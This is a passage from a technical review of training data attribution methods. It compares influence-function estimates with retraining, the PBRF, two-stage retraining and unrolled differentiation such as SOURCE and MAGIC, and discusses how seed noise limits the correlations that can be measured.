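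These distances alone are weak evidence that the estimates are accurate. Removing one example in several thousand may barely change the PBRF's outputs, in which case an estimator that always predicted no change would also come very close to them. To judge the linearization error, we would need to compare it with the distance between the PBRF and the original model, which Bae and colleagues do not list beside the five sizes.

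Much of each gap may also have little to do with the removed example. The non-convergence gap for the Concrete network was 0.082 with a reported spread of only 0.001, so it was nearly the same whichever example was removed. That would be expected if the gap mostly reflected longer training. The autoencoder's warm-start gap of 20.7 is similarly hard to attribute to one image among tens of thousands. The two runs probably ended at different weights for other reasons, including chance variation in training, which is discussed in a later section.

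### Correlations with retraining and with the PBRF

Testing how well the estimates separate examples with large effects from those with small ones requires a different measurement. Bae and colleagues compared the estimated change in test loss with the change under cold-start retraining, warm-start retraining and the PBRF. The correlations for the networks trained on MNIST were as follows.

| Network | Pearson, cold start | Pearson, warm start | Pearson, PBRF | Spearman, cold start | Spearman, warm start | Spearman, PBRF |
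|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Every network's estimates correlated better with the PBRF than with either kind of retraining. If each correlation rests on the 20 removed examples, the uncertainty is large. ResNet-20's Pearson correlation with warm-start retraining was 0.02, with a 95% interval from about −0.43 to 0.46. Its correlation with the PBRF was 0.81, with an interval from about 0.57 to 0.92. The intervals do not overlap, which supports a real difference between the targets, but the sample is too small to show whether the correlation with retraining is zero or moderately positive.

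The perceptron's cold-start correlation of −0.55 deserves little weight. The Spearman correlation for the same comparison is 0.01, and a second table for what appears to be the same experiment gives a Pearson correlation of −0.10.

LeNet provides the weakest evidence that influence functions approximate the PBRF. Its influence estimates have a Pearson correlation of 0.93 with the PBRF but a Spearman correlation of only 0.52, which can happen when a few removals have large effects and the estimates misorder the rest. With 20 examples, 0.52 is not clearly different from the Spearman correlation of 0.25 with warm-start retraining. A developer could probably use such estimates to find the one or two removals that matter most, but not to rank the others.

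The AlexNet results show why the distances in the previous table are hard to interpret. AlexNet's proximity and non-convergence gaps total only 0.119, less than a hundredth of its warm-start gap, so its warm-start models and its PBRF made very similar predictions. But the influence estimates had a Pearson correlation of 0.99 with the PBRF and only 0.51 with warm-start retraining. The effects of removing a single image must be so small that a difference of about 0.1 in the outputs can obscure them.

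Perceptrons trained on other datasets gave similar results. On Concrete, FashionMNIST and Energy, another small regression problem, the influence estimates had Pearson correlations between −0.11 and 0.16 with both kinds of retraining and between 0.90 and 0.97 with the PBRF. Bae and colleagues then recomputed the estimates with the Hessian instead of the Gauss-Newton matrix. The Spearman correlation with the PBRF fell on all four datasets, for example from 0.94 to 0.71 on Concrete. The correlation with warm-start retraining rose from 0.09 to 0.24 on Concrete and from 0.09 to 0.44 on Energy. Both changes fit the theory, which uses the Gauss-Newton matrix to approximate the PBRF and the Hessian to approximate retraining, although with so few examples the rises could be due to chance.

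### What agreement with the PBRF establishes

The influence estimate is a first-order approximation to the PBRF and shares its starting weights and damping, so the two must agree to some extent. The experiments show that this approximation usually remained accurate in these networks for a step of $1/N$, which removes a training example completely.

If LiSSA had solved the equations badly, or if the response to removal had been too nonlinear for a linear approximation, the estimates would have failed against the PBRF as well. They matched the PBRF, so neither problem explains their poor match with retraining. A more accurate solver would therefore do little to help developers of these networks predict retraining.

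The agreement doesn't show that the PBRF is worth predicting. Even from a correlation of 0.98, the developer of the digit classifier can't tell whether retraining without the mislabelled seven would correct the test prediction. Bae and colleagues argue that the usual reasons for computing influence don't require exact retraining results. They support this with a test on mislabelled data, described in a later section.

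The poor match with retraining also doesn't prove that the two targets rank examples differently. Bae and colleagues removed random examples, which avoids the selection problems of earlier experiments, but most random examples have tiny effects. Each retraining result came from a single run, so random differences between runs could hide effects of that size even if the estimates correctly predicted the average effect across runs.

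### What makes the gaps and errors larger

Bae and colleagues repeated the decomposition on the MNIST perceptron, varying one factor at a time. Widening the hidden layers from 16 to 8,192 units reduced the linearization error, consistent with earlier findings that wide networks behave more like linear functions of their weights. Training longer reduced the non-convergence gap. More weight decay reduced all the gaps and errors, which helps explain why Basu and colleagues found better agreement with retraining in regularized networks.

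More damping reduced the solver and linearization errors but increased the proximity gap, as the theory predicts. Depth had no strong effect between 1 and 15 layers, but Basu and colleagues, and later Hong and colleagues, found that influence estimates correlated less with retraining in deeper networks. The results may be compatible, because distances between outputs can stay the same while the ranking of examples gets worse.

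Removing more examples at once sharply increased the linearization error and also increased the warm-start gap. All the correlations above are for single removals, so they are weak evidence of how well summed estimates predict the PBRF for a large group, such as everything from one source. All these trends come from one type of network on one small dataset.

### Subtracting the effect of further training

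The PBRF differs from ordinary retraining in several ways at once, so it is useful to test targets that share only some of its features. Bae and colleagues tried one that they call two-stage retraining. Starting from $\theta^s$, they trained one copy of the model further on all the data and another copy further without $z$. They then added the difference between the two sets of weights to $\theta^s$:

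$$\theta^s+\big(\theta_{\text{without }z}-\theta_{\text{all}}\big).$$

In the five-number example, ordinary warm-start retraining shifts the model by $-0.5$. Subtracting the $+1$ shift from further training leaves $-1.5$, so the two-stage model predicts 1.5.

The two-stage retraining target differs from the PBRF even without damping, when the PBRF shift is $-1.75$. Two-stage retraining measures the example's pull after further training on all the data, which reduces the model's error on the 10 from 7 to 6. The PBRF uses the pull at the current weights, where the error is still 7.

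The two-stage results for the perceptrons fell between the other two when the estimates were computed from the Hessian. Each cell gives the Pearson correlation followed by the Spearman correlation.

| Dataset | Warm-start retraining | Two-stage retraining | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.24 / 0.37 | 0.52 / 0.61 | 0.85 / 0.71 |
| Energy | 0.44 / 0.57 | 0.92 / 0.75 | 0.95 / 0.83 |
| MNIST | 0.21 / −0.14 | 0.73 / 0.53 | 0.98 / 0.81 |
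| FashionMNIST | 0.05 / 0.24 | 0.69 / 0.52 | 0.91 / 0.88 |

This is stronger evidence for the estimates than their agreement with the PBRF, because two-stage retraining uses the ordinary training loss with no damping penalty. Much of the mismatch with warm-start retraining must come from the retrained model's extra training, since subtracting the effect of that training removes a large part of the mismatch.

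Two-stage retraining helps because it subtracts in the weights and then evaluates the test loss near $\theta^s$, where the influence estimate also takes its test gradient. After training for 50% more epochs, the test gradient may be quite different. Subtracting the same number from every measured change in loss for a fixed test example would leave the correlation unchanged.

### Further training as a standard of its own

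Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, approached the matter from the position of someone who has downloaded a trained model. Such a person may have the training data but not the training procedure or any intermediate versions of the model, and so cannot find out how much an example contributed during training. What they can measure is how sensitive the finished model is to the example. Wei and colleagues proposed further training as the standard for this sensitivity. In the notation used here, the score for training example $i$ is

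$$a_i=\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_{-i}(\xi))-L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_{\text{all}}(\xi))\big],$$

where $\xi$ is the random order in which training visits the examples, $\theta_{-i}$ are the weights after further training without example $i$, and $\theta_{\text{all}}$ are the weights after further training on everything. Unlike two-stage retraining, this subtracts the losses rather than the weights, and it averages over many random orders. Wei and colleagues prefer it to the PBRF because it uses an ordinary training objective, whereas the PBRF's objective is non-standard and chosen to be close to influence functions.

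They also derived what an influence function for this target should look like when training has not converged. If $\Delta$ is the approximate shift in the weights from further training on all the data, the estimated effect of removal on the weights is about

$$\frac1N(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i,\theta^s+\Delta).$$

The usual formula takes the gradient at $\theta^s$. In the five-number example without damping, the correction replaces the error of 7 with the error of 6. Wei and colleagues left the correction out of their experiments because they wanted to test existing methods.

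The experiments used perceptrons on four tabular datasets (including Concrete and Energy), a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, and BERT on classifying film-review phrases as positive or negative. The researchers left out 100 randomly chosen training examples from each tabular dataset and 50 from each of the others, one at a time, and averaged over 100 random orders. This took about 1,000 GPU hours for BERT alone. To leave an example out, they subtracted a small multiple of its loss from every batch's loss, so that the result depended less on which batch contained it.

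Subtracting the full-data run, as in the formula, still left an offset that varied between epochs on two of the datasets. For the main results, the average over all the left-out runs was subtracted instead. This also removes the average effect of leaving an example out, so the scores compare the chosen examples only with one another.

They measured agreement by cosine similarity, the dot product of two lists of scores divided by the product of their Euclidean norms. Overall scale does not affect cosine similarity or Pearson correlation, but a constant offset can lower cosine similarity.

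The simplest method, the dot product of the training and test gradients, was among the best at predicting the effects of a small amount of further training, but its estimates became less similar to the measured effects as training continued. Estimates based on influence functions were more stable and sometimes improved with further training, but they never matched the gradient dot product at its peak. Similarities were much lower on CIFAR-10 and the film reviews than on the tabular data. Almost all the measured effects for the film reviews were close to zero, with only one or two clear exceptions at either end, so any estimate had little to predict.

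The dot product's early advantage fits the theory, because a short run acts like strong damping, which reduces the influence formula to that dot product. Wei and colleagues also found that the similarities they measured rose as they increased the damping. The counterfactual target therefore depends on the amount of further training, much as the PBRF depends on $\lambda$, and no single $\lambda$ can suit every length of run. Wei and colleagues leave open how much further training is right.

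Averaging over more random orders raised the similarity in every case, and most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20. A single run of further training therefore makes gradient-based estimates look worse than they are. On Concrete and Energy, Wei and colleagues also compared the scores with retraining from scratch and found almost no correlation. This agrees with the cold-start results of Bae and colleagues on the same datasets, but Wei and colleagues used five times as many removed examples.

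Together with the two-stage results, these experiments show that influence functions describe small adjustments to a finished network better than they describe a new training run. Their estimates correlate very highly with the PBRF but less highly with the results of ordinary further training, particularly for larger image and text models.

### Using the PBRF to compare solvers

A fixed target also helps researchers choose between ways of computing the estimate. LiSSA may need thousands of steps, which is impractical for large language models. Grosse and colleagues replaced it with EK-FAC and computed influence for language models with up to 52 billion weights. When they checked both methods against the PBRF, EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and orders of magnitude faster.

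Comparing EK-FAC and LiSSA against retraining would be hard to interpret, even if the retraining were feasible. The two solvers could have similarly low correlations with retraining because both are inaccurate, or because both accurately estimate something else. Using the PBRF as the reference rules out the second explanation and leaves only linearization error and solver error. This was worth checking on language models because the Penn Treebank transformer had by far the largest linearization error in the decomposition. The results support using EK-FAC in place of LiSSA.

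### Exact targets that rank examples differently

In neural networks, an apparent difference between targets could always be noise or a failure to optimize. Li and colleagues therefore began with a regularized logistic regression on 20,000 FashionMNIST images, because its loss has a single minimum that they could find almost exactly. They changed one part of the target at a time and compared the resulting rankings of 1,000 training images for each of 1,000 test images.

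They used Kendall's $\tau$, the share of example pairs that appear in the same order in two rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders. A value of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70% of pairs.

They first varied the behaviour they measured, computing its exact change after one gradient step on a training image. Ranking the training images by the change in test loss and by the change in the correct label's score gave two rankings with a $\tau$ of only 0.41. Replacing the label's score with its margin over the highest other score raised $\tau$ to 0.75. Because the changes were computed exactly, better numerical methods could not make the rankings agree. Bae and colleagues' correlations all concern test loss, and a developer who cares about the margin between "seven" and "one" might need a different ranking.

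Changing the intervention made less difference. Li and colleagues compared exact leave-one-out removal with adding weight to an example and re-optimizing. The two rankings had a $\tau$ of 0.98 for an added weight of 0.00001, and 0.77 for a weight of 0.1. If the loss is an average over the training set, the larger weight is equivalent to adding 2,000 copies of one image, so we would expect the ranking to change. For changes of the size that removal involves, adding weight and subtracting it give nearly the same ranking in this model.

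The training process mattered most. One gradient step and five steps gave almost the same ranking ($\tau$ = 0.96), but the one-step ranking was nearly unrelated to the ranking from the damped inverse Hessian ($\tau$ = 0.04). This comparison is less clean than the others because the inverse-Hessian score is a linear approximation to re-optimization. The two rankings still shared 38% of their top twentieth, compared with 5% expected by chance, so developers who inspect only the highest-ranked images would see more overlap than they would expect from $\tau$.

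Li and colleagues repeated the tests on a small convolutional network trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The results for the behaviour and the training process were similar, but removal and added weight now gave unrelated rankings, with $\tau$ close to zero. Removing an image and giving it more weight should move the test loss in opposite directions, but this happened for only 5% to 11% of the training images. The two nearly always moved the loss in the same direction, as would happen if re-optimization continued the network's unfinished training and this changed the loss more than the image did. The disagreement therefore probably comes from non-convergence, and is weak evidence that removing and reweighting an image are different questions for that network.

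## Calculations that follow the whole training run

An influence function uses only a model's final parameters, so it ignores how long training lasted and when the model saw each example. Unrolled differentiation treats the whole training run as a function that turns the weights given to the examples into a final model, and differentiates that function. The result estimates how the final model would have differed if one example had counted for less at every step of the same run. This calculation doesn't require the model to have reached a minimum of the loss or a matrix to be invertible, but it has to follow every training step.

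### The recursion

Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a short distance against the gradient of the training loss. If $\eta$ is the step size and example $z$ is down-weighted by $\varepsilon$, step $t$ is

$$\theta_{t+1}(\varepsilon)=\theta_t(\varepsilon)-\eta\big[\nabla J(\theta_t(\varepsilon))-\varepsilon\nabla L(z,\theta_t(\varepsilon))\big].$$

Let $r_t$ be the derivative of $\theta_t$ with respect to $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon=0$. The initial weights don't depend on the data, so $r_0=0$. Differentiating both sides of the update gives

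$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta H_t)\,r_t+\eta\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t),$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the training loss at $\theta_t$. The second term is the new push that comes from giving $z$ less weight at this step. The first term carries forward the effect of all the earlier pushes. In a direction with curvature $h$, each step multiplies that effect by $1-\eta h$.

With a step size $\eta$ of 0.5 and a curvature of 1, each step multiplies the earlier effect by 0.5. With a curvature of $-0.1$, each step multiplies it by 1.05, so after 100 steps the effect is about 130 times as large. The effect also grows if the curvature is greater than $2/\eta$, but it then changes sign at every step.

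Most networks train on a small batch of examples at a time. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) gives the recursion for this case. It uses the curvature of the current batch and includes the push only at steps whose batch contains $z$. After the last step $T$, multiplying $r_T$ by $\varepsilon$ and by the test gradient gives the estimated change in test loss. If training converges to a minimum and $r_t$ also converges, the recursion reduces to $r=H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^\star)$, the influence function.

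### Following five numbers

An example with the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 shows how the two calculations differ before that point. Gradient descent starts at $\theta=0$ with a step size of 0.5, and removing the 10 corresponds to $\varepsilon=0.2$. The Hessian is always 1. The gradient for the 10 is $-10$ at the start, so $r_1=0.5\times(-10)=-5$ and the estimated shift is $0.2\times(-5)=-1.0$. The first step takes the model to 2, where the gradient for the 10 is $-8$, so $r_2=0.5\times(-5)+0.5\times(-8)=-6.5$ and the estimate is $-1.3$.

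The table compares these estimates with the true shifts and with the undamped influence estimate at the same weights. The true shifts come from repeating the same steps with the 10 at zero weight.

| After | Model | Unrolled estimate | True shift | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 2 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.6 |
| Step 2 | 3 | −1.3 | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| Step 3 | 3.5 | −1.35 | −1.54 | −1.3 |
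| Convergence | 4 | −1.2 | −1.5 | −1.2 |

The unrolled estimate has only linearization error. It is exact after one step, because both runs start from the same weights and the first step's effect is proportional to $\varepsilon$. Later the estimate is too small, because removing the 10 also removes its share of the curvature, so earlier effects fade more slowly in the true run than in the estimate.

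The influence estimate after one step is 60% too large because it assumes that the push has already had its full effect. After two steps it matches the true shift exactly, but only because two errors of 0.1 cancel. The estimate overstates the derivative, and it understates the shift by ignoring the change in curvature. A researcher who tested the formula only after two steps would wrongly conclude that it predicts retraining perfectly.

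In these runs, the other four numbers keep their weight of one fifth after the 10 is removed. An earlier section averaged the loss over those four instead, which is equivalent to taking slightly larger steps, so that run reached 1.875 after two steps and this one reaches 1.6. Both runs converge to 2.5. If training stops early, a researcher therefore also has to decide whether removing an example should change the step size.

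### How long a prediction lasts

*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) examines which assumption behind influence functions causes their poor match with retraining. It first shows that the formula doesn't need a convex loss. If the Hessian is invertible, there are weights near the finished model where the reweighted loss has the same gradient as the original loss had at the finished model. The influence formula gives the rate at which these weights move with $\varepsilon$. For the five-number model stopped at 3, that gradient is $-1$, and removing the 10 moves the matching point to 1.25, a shift of $-1.75$, which equals that of the undamped PBRF. But retraining would not necessarily end there.

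They then derived the effect of reweighting on the whole training run, in a form equivalent to the recursion above. The derivation showed that a term is missing from TracIn, a popular method that multiplies training and test gradients at saved points of the run and adds up the products. TracIn treats the steps as independent, although a change at one step alters all the later ones. For the five numbers, adding up the pushes without the curvature term gives shifts of $-1.0$, $-1.8$ and $-2.5$ after the first three steps. Near convergence, the sum still grows in magnitude by 0.6 per step, although the true shift has settled at $-1.5$.

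Their main concern was that two runs may drift too far apart for any first-order prediction. Let $S$ be the sum of all the step sizes. If the loss and its gradient can't change faster than a rate $A$, and reweighting changes the gradient by at most $C\varepsilon$, the distance between the two runs' weights is at most

$$C\varepsilon S\,(1+e^{2AS}).$$

A bound that grows exponentially may be far too pessimistic, so Schioppa and colleagues measured the actual distance. They took partly trained models, BERT on classifying the sentiment of film reviews and a ResNet on CIFAR-10, and continued training with and without extra weight on 16 examples, keeping the batches in the same order. The distance between the two sets of parameters grew exponentially with $S$, quickly at first and then more slowly.

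A first-order prediction can still be accurate despite this growth. At any fixed length of training, the bound is proportional to $\varepsilon$, so a large derivative could correctly predict a large difference. The prediction fails when the two runs are so far apart that they have different gradients and curvature. Faster divergence makes this happen sooner, or for smaller changes in weight.

A second experiment tested the predictions themselves. Schioppa and colleagues reduced the weight of each of 32 training examples in turn, continued training and recorded the change in loss on 16 test examples at every step. They compared these changes with influence scores computed from the model's starting weights, and repeated the procedure nine times. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps but soon fell to around zero. For the ResNet, it was lower from the start and declined steadily.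 Schioppa and colleagues concluded that influence methods can predict the effects of only a limited amount of further training, and that judging them by retraining from scratch is a mistake.

The scores in this experiment came from the starting weights and stayed fixed during training. The result therefore shows how quickly information from one point in training goes out of date, but not whether a derivative taken through every training step would also have lost accuracy.

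### Dividing the run into segments

Following every step is hard in a large network. The recursion needs no stored history, but it must carry a separate vector, with one entry per weight, for each training example of interest. Working backwards from a test example covers all the training examples at once, but requires the weights from every step in reverse order. As far as Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) knew, the largest network to which anyone had applied exact unrolling had 300,000 weights.

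In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, they proposed an approximation called SOURCE that needs only a few saved versions of the model. It divides training into segments and treats the gradient and the curvature as steady within each one. Suppose a segment has $K$ steps of size $\eta$, an average Hessian $\bar H$ and an average gradient $\bar g$ for the example. The part of any earlier effect that survives the segment is

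$$\bar S=\exp(-\eta K\bar H),$$

and the effect that the segment adds is, apart from a factor of $1/N$,

$$\bar r=(I-\bar S)\,\bar H^{-1}\bar g.$$

With three segments, the estimated shift in the weights from removing the example is $\frac1N(\bar S_3\bar S_2\bar r_1+\bar S_3\bar r_2+\bar r_3)$. The factors $\bar S_2$ and $\bar S_3$ account for how training in the later segments can shrink the example's earlier contributions.

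The expression for $\bar r$ closely resembles a damped influence function. The next table shows the factor by which each method multiplies a gradient along a direction with a given curvature, for a segment of 100 steps of size 0.1.

| Curvature | Undamped influence | SOURCE | Influence with damping 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

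In the undamped formula, only the curvature limits how far the weights can move, while 100 steps of size 0.1 can multiply a steady gradient by at most 10. Damping of $1/(\eta K)$, here 0.1, imposes nearly the same limit. Researchers usually choose the damping by hand, but this derivation ties it to the length of training, so training twice as long halves the damping. An influence function with this damping is roughly SOURCE with a single segment, except that it uses the gradient and Hessian at the final weights instead of averaging them over the run.

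SOURCE can handle models trained in stages because it can divide training into more than one segment. If the second stage has the 100 steps in the table, less than 1/20,000 of the first stage's effect remains in a direction with curvature 1, but 99.9% remains where the curvature is 0.0001. An influence function can't distinguish the stages. Using one requires merging the two datasets and assuming that the final weights are optimal for both, which is often false because networks forget earlier data.

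Bae, Lin and colleagues saved six versions of each model and divided training into three segments. They estimated curvature with EK-FAC, so SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as an influence function that uses EK-FAC once. A faster variant averages the weights within each segment and takes three times as much computation as that influence function. One test used a perceptron trained on about a tenth of FashionMNIST and compared the estimates with retraining on random halves of that data.

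| Method | LDS, scores from one run | LDS, scores averaged over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Hydra (unrolling without curvature) | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE, faster variant | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

Hydra stores the weights from every step but sets the Hessian to zero, which leaves out how effects fade during training. It did worse than an influence function that uses only the final weights, so following the whole run is of little use if the calculation ignores this fading.

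Some of SOURCE's advantage over influence functions may come from damping. The influence functions in this comparison used a damping of 0.00000001, which Bae, Lin and colleagues chose for consistency with TRAK. Their own formula suggests a damping of about 0.005 for each third of this training run, which is roughly half a million times larger. They did not report results for influence functions with the larger value. The rest of the method also seems to contribute, since SOURCE usually had a higher LDS with three segments than with one.

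SOURCE's advantage was clearest for models that don't meet the assumptions behind influence functions. One test used networks trained for only three epochs on data with 30% of the labels or target values wrong. Influence functions did worse than TracIn on these networks, though they had done better than TracIn on networks trained for longer. Another test used networks trained first on images at several rotations and then on images at a new rotation. The task was to attribute the final predictions to images from the first stage. In both tests, SOURCE's scores from a single run usually beat the other methods' scores averaged over ten runs.

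Bae, Lin and colleagues also removed the images that each method ranked as most helpful to a correct prediction, retrained, and counted how many of 100 test predictions became wrong. Removing the images SOURCE ranked highest made more predictions wrong than removing those ranked highest by the other methods, even on CIFAR-10, the one dataset where SOURCE did not have the highest LDS. This test is closer to the case of the misread seven than the LDS is, because a developer with a suspect prediction wants to find the few images responsible for it.

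### Differentiating one run exactly

SOURCE averages over the order of the training examples. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead fixes the initial weights, the data order and every other random choice, and computes the exact derivative of that one run. The target is the model that the same run would have produced without some of its data.

MAGIC works backwards from the loss on a test example. At each step, it records how much each example in the batch contributed through that step, then converts the derivative with respect to the weights after the step into one with respect to the weights before it. For three steps on the five numbers, this gives the same result as the recursion. The third step contributes $0.5\times(-7)=-3.5$. The second contributes half of $0.5\times(-8)$, or $-2$, because half of its effect remains after the third step, and the first contributes a quarter of $0.5\times(-10)$,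 or $-1.25$. The sum is $-6.75$, and multiplying it by 0.2 gives the $-1.35$ in the table.

MAGIC uses an algorithm called REPLAY to avoid storing every intermediate model. According to *GUILD* (2026), which applies MAGIC to training data for robots, REPLAY saves occasional versions of the model and recovers any other by repeating the training steps from the nearest saved one. For a run of $T$ steps, the number of saved versions grows as $\log T$, and the total number of steps is about $T+T\log T$. In practice, the derivative for one test example takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

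Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on three tasks: training a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, and fine-tuning Gemma-2B to follow instructions. They repeated each run without random parts of the training data and compared the test losses with the predictions. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 for the ResNet and 0.97 for Gemma. The existing methods they tried, TRAK and influence functions with EK-FAC, reached at most 0.25 on the ResNet and did no better than guessing on Gemma.

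MAGIC's predictions were also close to the true losses in absolute terms, whereas the other two methods' predictions had the wrong order of magnitude. *Bergson* (2026), a paper on an open-source attribution library, likewise reports correlations of about 0.98 between MAGIC's predictions and the measured results for a fine-tuned GPT-2.

These scores are not comparable with SOURCE's 0.46, because SOURCE predicted averages over several runs after half the data was removed, while MAGIC predicted a single repeatable run that kept at least 80% of its data. The comparison with TRAK and EK-FAC within Ilyas and Engstrom's experiments is also somewhat uneven, because TRAK estimates how an average model would respond and influence functions don't use the order of the data.

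A single derivative gives predictions for every subset of the training data, but only for one test example. For one CIFAR-10 image, MAGIC took 15 minutes on a single graphics processor, and the other methods took 20 to 100 times as long. MAGIC's running time rises in proportion to the number of test images, while that of the others barely changes, so its advantage would disappear between 20 and 100 images. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) addresses this problem by trying to recover the derivatives for many test examples together.

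Unrolling also requires access to the training run. Developers of open-weight language models such as Llama and Qwen usually release only the final weights. *Bergson* notes that someone who downloads such a model can therefore apply MAGIC or SOURCE to their own fine-tuning but not to the original training. For pretraining data, they can only use methods that work from the final weights.

### Smooth training runs

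Even an exact derivative is useful for predicting the effect of removing an example only if it stays roughly constant as the example's weight drops to zero. Ilyas and Engstrom require training to be smooth in this sense, so that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the change in the output. If the output jumps up and down as the weight varies, the slope at one point is a poor guide to the effect of removing the example.

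Many standard training procedures fail this requirement, so researchers may have to alter them first. Adam, a common optimizer, divides each gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. The slope of a square root becomes infinite at zero, so Ilyas and Engstrom added a small positive constant under the root to keep the derivative bounded. They also had their ResNet pool its features with a smooth function instead of the maximum, because the maximum has kinks.

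Another remedy is to train for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point. The derivative then leaves out everything the model learned from the data during those steps, so a developer could not use it to check whether the mislabelled seven harmed the model at the very start of training.

These conditions limit how far the results generalize. The ResNet trained for only about 600 steps, and the two language models started from pretrained weights, so there is no comparable result for training a large language model from scratch. Ilyas and Engstrom argue that when a training procedure is not smooth, no method that adds up scores for individual examples can predict its results well.

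### Which approximation fails

MAGIC computes the derivative without approximation, so any systematic error in its predictions comes from assuming that the effect of removing data is linear. Its high LDS at 1% removal shows that this error was small. For these networks, retraining is predictable to first order if the run is smooth, its random choices stay fixed, and the removed data are a small random part of the training set. The LDS fell as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20%, which we would expect if the effect is nonlinear.

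This result contradicts the broad version of Schioppa and colleagues' conclusion, that influence methods can never predict retraining. It is compatible with their experiment, since scores computed at a single point in training may stop being accurate within a few steps even if a derivative along the whole run remains accurate.

It also indicates that EK-FAC's low scores come mostly from how it approximates the derivative, because MAGIC predicted the same runs using the same straight-line extrapolation. But EK-FAC differs from MAGIC mainly in two ways, since it takes the gradient and curvature from the final weights and also simplifies the curvature. Ilyas and Engstrom did not test the exact Hessian at the final weights, which would have separated the effects of these two differences. Hong and colleagues' experiments on small networks suggest that both matter, since the exact Hessian usually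 predicted retraining better than EK-FAC but still did poorly in deep networks.

A low score here isn't evidence that EK-FAC fails at constrained unlearning, which adjusts the finished model rather than changing the training run. Researchers following up on MAGIC have therefore matched their tests to what MAGIC estimates. In *MathaMAGICal* (2026), for example, the retraining checks resume from a saved optimizer state and use the data in the same order.

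Even an exact derivative can miss the effect of removing particular examples. In the two-weight model that fits both of its training points exactly, the unrolled estimate for the second point tends to zero as training converges, but cold-start retraining without that point gives a different model. Although the run is deterministic and each step is smooth, its final result jumps when the point's weight in the loss reaches zero. Tests that remove examples at random rarely cover such cases, just as they rarely remove all ten copies of the mislabelled seven.

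## When training runs differ by chance

Training a neural network twice on the same data usually produces two different models, because the initial weights and the order of the training examples are random. Both models may classify most images correctly but have different losses on a particular test image. A developer who retrains once without the mislabelled seven therefore can't tell how much of the change in test loss came from removing it rather than from chance.

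MAGIC avoids this problem by repeating one run with every random choice fixed. Another option is to average over many runs and measure how the typical model would change. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that influence functions estimate this typical change under retraining. If they are right, many of the low correlations in earlier sections may come from noisy measurements rather than a difference in counterfactual target.

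### How many runs it takes to detect one example

A random seed is the number that determines a training run's random choices. The signal-to-noise ratio for removing one example is the average change in test loss that the removal causes, divided by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the test loss across seeds.

Suppose the shift is a tenth of $\sigma$, the standard deviation between seeds. We train $n$ models with the example and $n$ without it, all with different seeds, and compare the two averages. The difference has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. For the shift to reach 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for significance, $n$ must be about 770. With that many, we would still detect the shift only half the time, because random error is as likely to shrink the measured difference as to enlarge it. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 1,570 models of each kind, or more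 than 3,100 training runs for a single example.

Using each seed twice, once with the example and once without, can reduce the number of runs needed. If the two losses for a seed have a correlation of 0.99, about 16 pairs of runs are enough. But this benefit disappears if the paired runs diverge. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that with a fixed batch size, removing one example moves later examples into different batches, and small differences can grow until the two runs end in quite different regions of parameter space.

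Most experiments compare estimated and measured effects across several removed examples. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the true average effects across those examples. If a researcher averages $n$ independent runs for each one, even perfect estimates of the average effects will have an expected correlation of only about

$$\sqrt{\frac{n(s/\sigma)^2}{1+n(s/\sigma)^2}}$$

with the measurements. The runs on the full data don't appear in this formula, because for a given test example they only add the same constant to every measured effect. With $s/\sigma=0.1$, the limits are as follows.

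| Runs per removed example | Expected correlation for perfect estimates |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.71 |
| 430 | 0.90 |

This may explain why the scores of all the methods dropped sharply in the tests of SOURCE when the training subsets left out only one example. In these tests, Bae, Lin and colleagues computed the LDS for subsets of different sizes, training up to 100 models on each subset. Averaging over more runs raised the scores of several methods, as we would expect if noise in the retraining results was lowering them.

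### Attribution scores across repeated runs

In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured this variation for every pair of training and test images in two small datasets. One had 150 training and 900 test images from three MNIST classes, and the other had 500 of each from CIFAR-10. They trained the model ten times on all the data and ten times with each training image left out in turn, and kept the last five saved versions of the model from each run. The ten runs started from different initial weights in one set of experiments, and from the same weights but with different batch orders in another.

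For each pair of images, they tested whether the average change in test loss differed from zero. They did the same for influence estimates and for two simpler scores, the dot product and the cosine similarity of the training and test gradients. The table gives the average p-values for a two-layer convolutional network. A high p-value means the score was small compared with the noise.

| Data | What varied | Leave-one-out retraining | Influence estimate | Gradient dot product | Gradient cosine |
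|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Initial weights | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.363 | 0.003 |
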